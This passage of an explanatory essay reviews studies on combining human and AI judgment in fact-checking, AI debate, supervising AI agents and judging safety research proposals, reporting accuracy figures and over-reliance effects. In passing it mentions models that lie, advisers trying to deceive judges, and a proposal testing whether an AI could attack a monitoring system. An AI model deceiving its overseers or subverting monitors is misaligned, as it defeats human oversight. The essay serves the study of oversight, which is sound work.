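Models have since become much more accurate. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave short factual questions to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and to paid participants. The model answered 98.3% correctly, while the participants' majority answer was right 81.7% of the time. The researchers dropped these questions from their main analysis because people could barely improve on the model's answers.

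The verdicts in DeVerna's experiment are therefore of little use for judging current models, which also write Community Notes that raters like about as much as human ones. But the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found makes human review harder to justify as models improve, because the AI is now more often the better judge. A person's contribution still depends on finding the remaining mistakes, and greater model accuracy doesn't make those easier to find.

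### Sending each claim to people or to AI

A person who reviews every AI verdict has many chances to overrule a correct one. Another approach is to let the AI decide the claims it is confident about and send only the rest to people. This invented example with 1,000 claims shows how routing can beat both the AI and the people, even when the people are less accurate overall:

| Correct verdicts | 800 claims the AI is confident about | 200 claims it is unsure about | All 1,000 |
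|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 760 (95%) | 120 (60%) | 880 |
| People alone | 640 (80%) | 140 (70%) | 780 |
| AI decides the 800, people the 200 | 760 | 140 | 900 |

People check only a fifth of the claims, and accuracy rises from 88% to 90%.

The gain disappears if the AI is no more accurate when it is confident. If it were right about 88% of the claims in both groups, sending 200 of them to people would reduce the number of correct answers to 844. The gain also disappears if the AI gets good enough at difficult claims. A newer model that was right about 150 of the 200 would do better without human help. Routing also can't correct the 40 claims that the AI is confident about but gets wrong, because nobody checks them.

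Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters per sentence had already judged whether it was accurate. The AI fact-checker split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the majority verdict. They measured the AI's confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority.

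The AI alone judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Ordinary paid raters, deciding by majority vote with five or six people per sentence, judged 80.6% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the raters did better, with 71.3% correct compared with the AI's 60.5%. Sending those 280 sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and also showing them the quotations and search results the AI had found raised it to 91.3%. That was almost 30% fewer mistakes than the AI made alone, although people had looked at only 15% of the sentences.

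The true gain is probably a little smaller. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off after seeing which values worked best on these same sentences, so it may work less well on new ones. Practice may account for some of the last two points, because people from earlier rounds could take part again in the quotation test. In a later round, raters working alone had improved from 75.1% to 82.7%, and routing reached 90.3%, with no further benefit from AI help.

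### The kinds of help people rely on too much

Jain and colleagues also tested which parts of the AI's work raters should see. They compared one group that worked alone with nine groups that saw different parts, using the sentences the AI was least sure about. The table gives individual accuracy for three of the groups:

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
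|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is a calculation from the other figures.)

People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict relied on it too much. Following the AI helped when it was right, but when it was wrong they made errors they would often have avoided alone, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. People who saw only quotations did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. Software had checked that the quotations appeared on the web pages, so a rater could draw a sound conclusion from them even if the AI had not.

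Common remedies didn't stop raters from copying the AI's mistakes. They did so even though the screen warned them that the AI could be wrong, and even when it showed the AI's confidence alongside the verdict. In a further test, the researchers offered to double people's hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct, but those who saw the verdict relied on it just as much.

The AI misjudged 40% of the sentences used to get these results, and verdicts are more useful when the AI is usually right. If the percentages in the table also held for ordinary sentences, of which the AI judged 88% correctly, people would score about 81% with the verdict and 77% with quotations alone. But they would score 88% by always copying the AI, so there would be little reason to involve them.

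The best kind of help also depends on the rater's experience. Once people had practised, quotations no longer made a measurable difference, and those who saw the AI's full analysis, verdict and confidence did worse than people with no help. A platform that tested its tools only on newcomers could adopt ones that make its experienced contributors do worse.

### Two AIs arguing before a judge

A person who sees one AI's argument may not notice what it leaves out. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, hoping it would be easier to expose a false argument than to defend one. Later experiments supported this mainly when the debaters knew something the judge didn't, such as the text of a story only they could read.

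Jain and colleagues included a minimal version, in which raters saw one AI write-up for each side and the AIs didn't reply to each other. Raters scored 64.9%, no better than people without help. They didn't copy the AI's mistakes, but they gained nothing when it was right. The two write-ups contained twice as much text as any other kind of help, so many raters may have ignored them.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested a fuller version on 121 claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. They surveyed 650 people and selected 68 as judges, 34 with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. Each judge first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o then argued for three rounds, citing sources, while the judge asked questions.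 In the comparison condition, a single copy argued for one side, chosen at random, so it was wrong about half the time. Each condition had 448 sessions of about 11 minutes.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

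Debate improved accuracy by about seven percentage points in both groups. The paper's headline figure of 15.2 points for people with mainstream views is the gap in accuracy between the debate and single-adviser conditions after the arguments, so about half of it comes from the single adviser making people less accurate. For sceptics the corresponding gap is 4.7 points, which could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two gaps could also easily be due to chance, so there is no firm evidence that debate works better for one group than for the other.

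The single adviser was very persuasive when wrong. When judges started with the correct answer and the adviser argued against it, only 49% still had it at the end. People with mainstream views gave up a correct answer in 8.6% of all debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of all single-adviser sessions.

But advisers in everyday use are wrong less than half the time. In the paper, judges ended up right in about 84% of sessions when the single adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. These figures imply that an adviser that was right roughly 70% of the time would leave judges about as accurate as a debate did, and a more reliable one would leave them more accurate. Debate is useful mainly when the adviser may be trying to deceive people or nobody knows how reliable it is, which is why AI safety researchers are interested in it.

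Judges remained overconfident even after debates. Their Brier score was 0.231, only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have gotten by always saying 50%. With the single adviser, their score was worse, at 0.335.

Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the debates. With no special instructions, it was right in 69.8% of debates, about the same as the people. When it took on a participant's age, politics and views on COVID-19, it was right in 78.5%, more often than the participants themselves. An accurate AI judge would save a person 11 minutes per claim. But the debaters were also GPT-4o, so the judge and the debaters probably shared some errors.

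### Harder tasks and AI misbehaviour

Two larger studies in 2026 tested whether routing works beyond short factual claims. Rishub Jain, who led the DeepMind paper, also led both studies, so they are not independent replications. But Jain had no obvious reason to want the earlier success to look fragile.

Xu and colleagues tested routing between people and GPT-5-mini on 1,586 questions about science, long documents, web research and deception. The model alone was right 68.9% of the time, and routing raised this to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect router would have reached about 78%. The actual router identified almost none of those cases because the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. The success of DeepMind's fact-checker had depended on it being noticeably less confident when it was likely to be wrong.

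Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks closer to supervising AI, such as deciding whether an AI agent's plan was safe or whether a model was lying. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time, and a majority vote of three people was right 62.5% of the time. A perfect method of choosing between the two answers in each case would have been right 78.0% of the time.

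The researchers tried 260 combinations of task, model, confidence measure and type of human help. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, routing averaged 0.3 points below the better of the AI and the people. Some combinations gained and others lost, but nobody could have known in advance which to use.

The large potential gain doesn't apply to AI work in general, because Shi and colleagues left out tests on which models scored above 70%. Still, people made different mistakes from AI on the tests they used. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini. A person therefore gave a more useful second opinion than another leading model, despite being somewhat less accurate.

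AI help made people's mistakes more like the AI's. In one version, raters saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet in random order, with a short reason for each. On questions Sonnet got wrong when it worked alone, people's majority answer was right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with it. On questions Sonnet got right, people improved by 7.3 points. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a company that measured only that would not notice that its reviewers were catching far fewer of the AI's mistakes.

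Offering alternatives wasn't enough to make people think independently. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on a test of lying and 16% on a test about people's emotions, even though they didn't know which answer was Sonnet's top one. Presumably, either Sonnet wrote more convincing reasons for its top answer, or people and the AI made the same mistakes.

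The same thing happened with dangerous plans. People recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with the list of answers, and 84.9% when the AI split the question into parts and filled in most of them. With help, they were better at recognising safe plans, but missing an unsafe plan is usually the more serious mistake. These comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because the researchers don't claim that the groups differed only in the help they received.

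Splitting tasks into parts has had mixed results. Xu and colleagues found that, on the questions GPT-5-mini was least sure about, splitting raised people's accuracy by 25 points on long documents and 10 points on web research, but did not improve it on detecting deception. The model's questions tended to be about the subject of a conversation rather than whether someone in it was lying. A reviewer can answer every question correctly and still miss the deception if none of the questions address it.

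The danger of copying an AI's verdict thus carries over from short factual claims to supervising AI, but the gains from routing mostly don't. Neither follow-up tested DeepMind's most successful kind of help, quotations without a verdict, so nobody knows yet whether it would work for supervision. It may be hard to adapt, because a web page can settle whether phosphorus feeds algae but not whether an agent's plan for a particular kitchen is safe. The nearest equivalent might be the result of a test run, which a person could interpret without reading the AI's opinion of it.

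### Choosing between research proposals

The experiments so far all used tasks with known answers, but much of the AI work that people may need to supervise has none. For example, some AI companies hope that models will take over much of AI safety research, and a person or a model will have to decide which proposals to pursue. The results of those projects may take months, and the proposals that nobody pursues will never produce any.

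*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used experienced researchers' preferences in place of an answer key. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for safety research, such as a plan to test whether an AI could attack a monitoring system more effectively after observing it from inside. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, and four of them judged each one. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to identify which proposal in each pair a researcher preferred.

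The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another experienced researcher and 50% for guessing.

Even the 60% may be partly luck. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, and if all 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested had tossed coins, the best would typically have scored about 60%. There is some evidence of real ability, because Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and it improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the test on three newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). Two scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

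Each proposal responded to a prompt about a research problem. Models scored low partly because they often judged proposals by how closely they answered the prompt, which the instructions told them not to do. When the researchers removed the prompt, accuracy rose by 17 points on pairs of proposals that shared one, though there were only 18 such pairs. Models also changed their estimates by up to 25 points when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order. Problems like these may be fairly easy to fix, so the low scores don't prove that models lack research judgment.

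The human figure of 77% describes unusually clear choices. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another on 53% of pairs, barely more than chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% when Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's revised scores with those of people from a different discussion. Agreement rose to 68% only among judgments in which a researcher felt strongly confident, which were fewer than one in five. The test uses only those judgments, and only where the researcher's scores differed by at least two points. On typical pairs, a model that matched one expert perfectly would still disagree with another expert about half the time.

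The researchers also had only about ten minutes for each proposal, six to read and score it and four to discuss it. Rahman's judges spent 11 minutes on a single claim about COVID-19. With a day for each proposal, the researchers might have agreed more or found better reasons to disagree.

Routing worked at DeepMind because researchers had an answer key and could check that the AI was usually right when it was confident. TASTE has no answer key, so researchers could check only whether a confident model tends to agree with people, who might be wrong. Training a model to match experts' preferences would carry the same risk as training X's AI writers on raters' approval.

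In the recorded discussions, about 17% of the disagreements arose because somebody had misread a proposal, and 9% because somebody didn't know about earlier research. An assistant that pointed to the relevant passage or paper could resolve many of these, much as quotations helped DeepMind's raters. But 23% came from different expectations, for example about whether a technique would work on future models, and 21% from different views of what makes research valuable. An AI can set out both sides of these disagreements, but it couldn't settle them by quoting a source.
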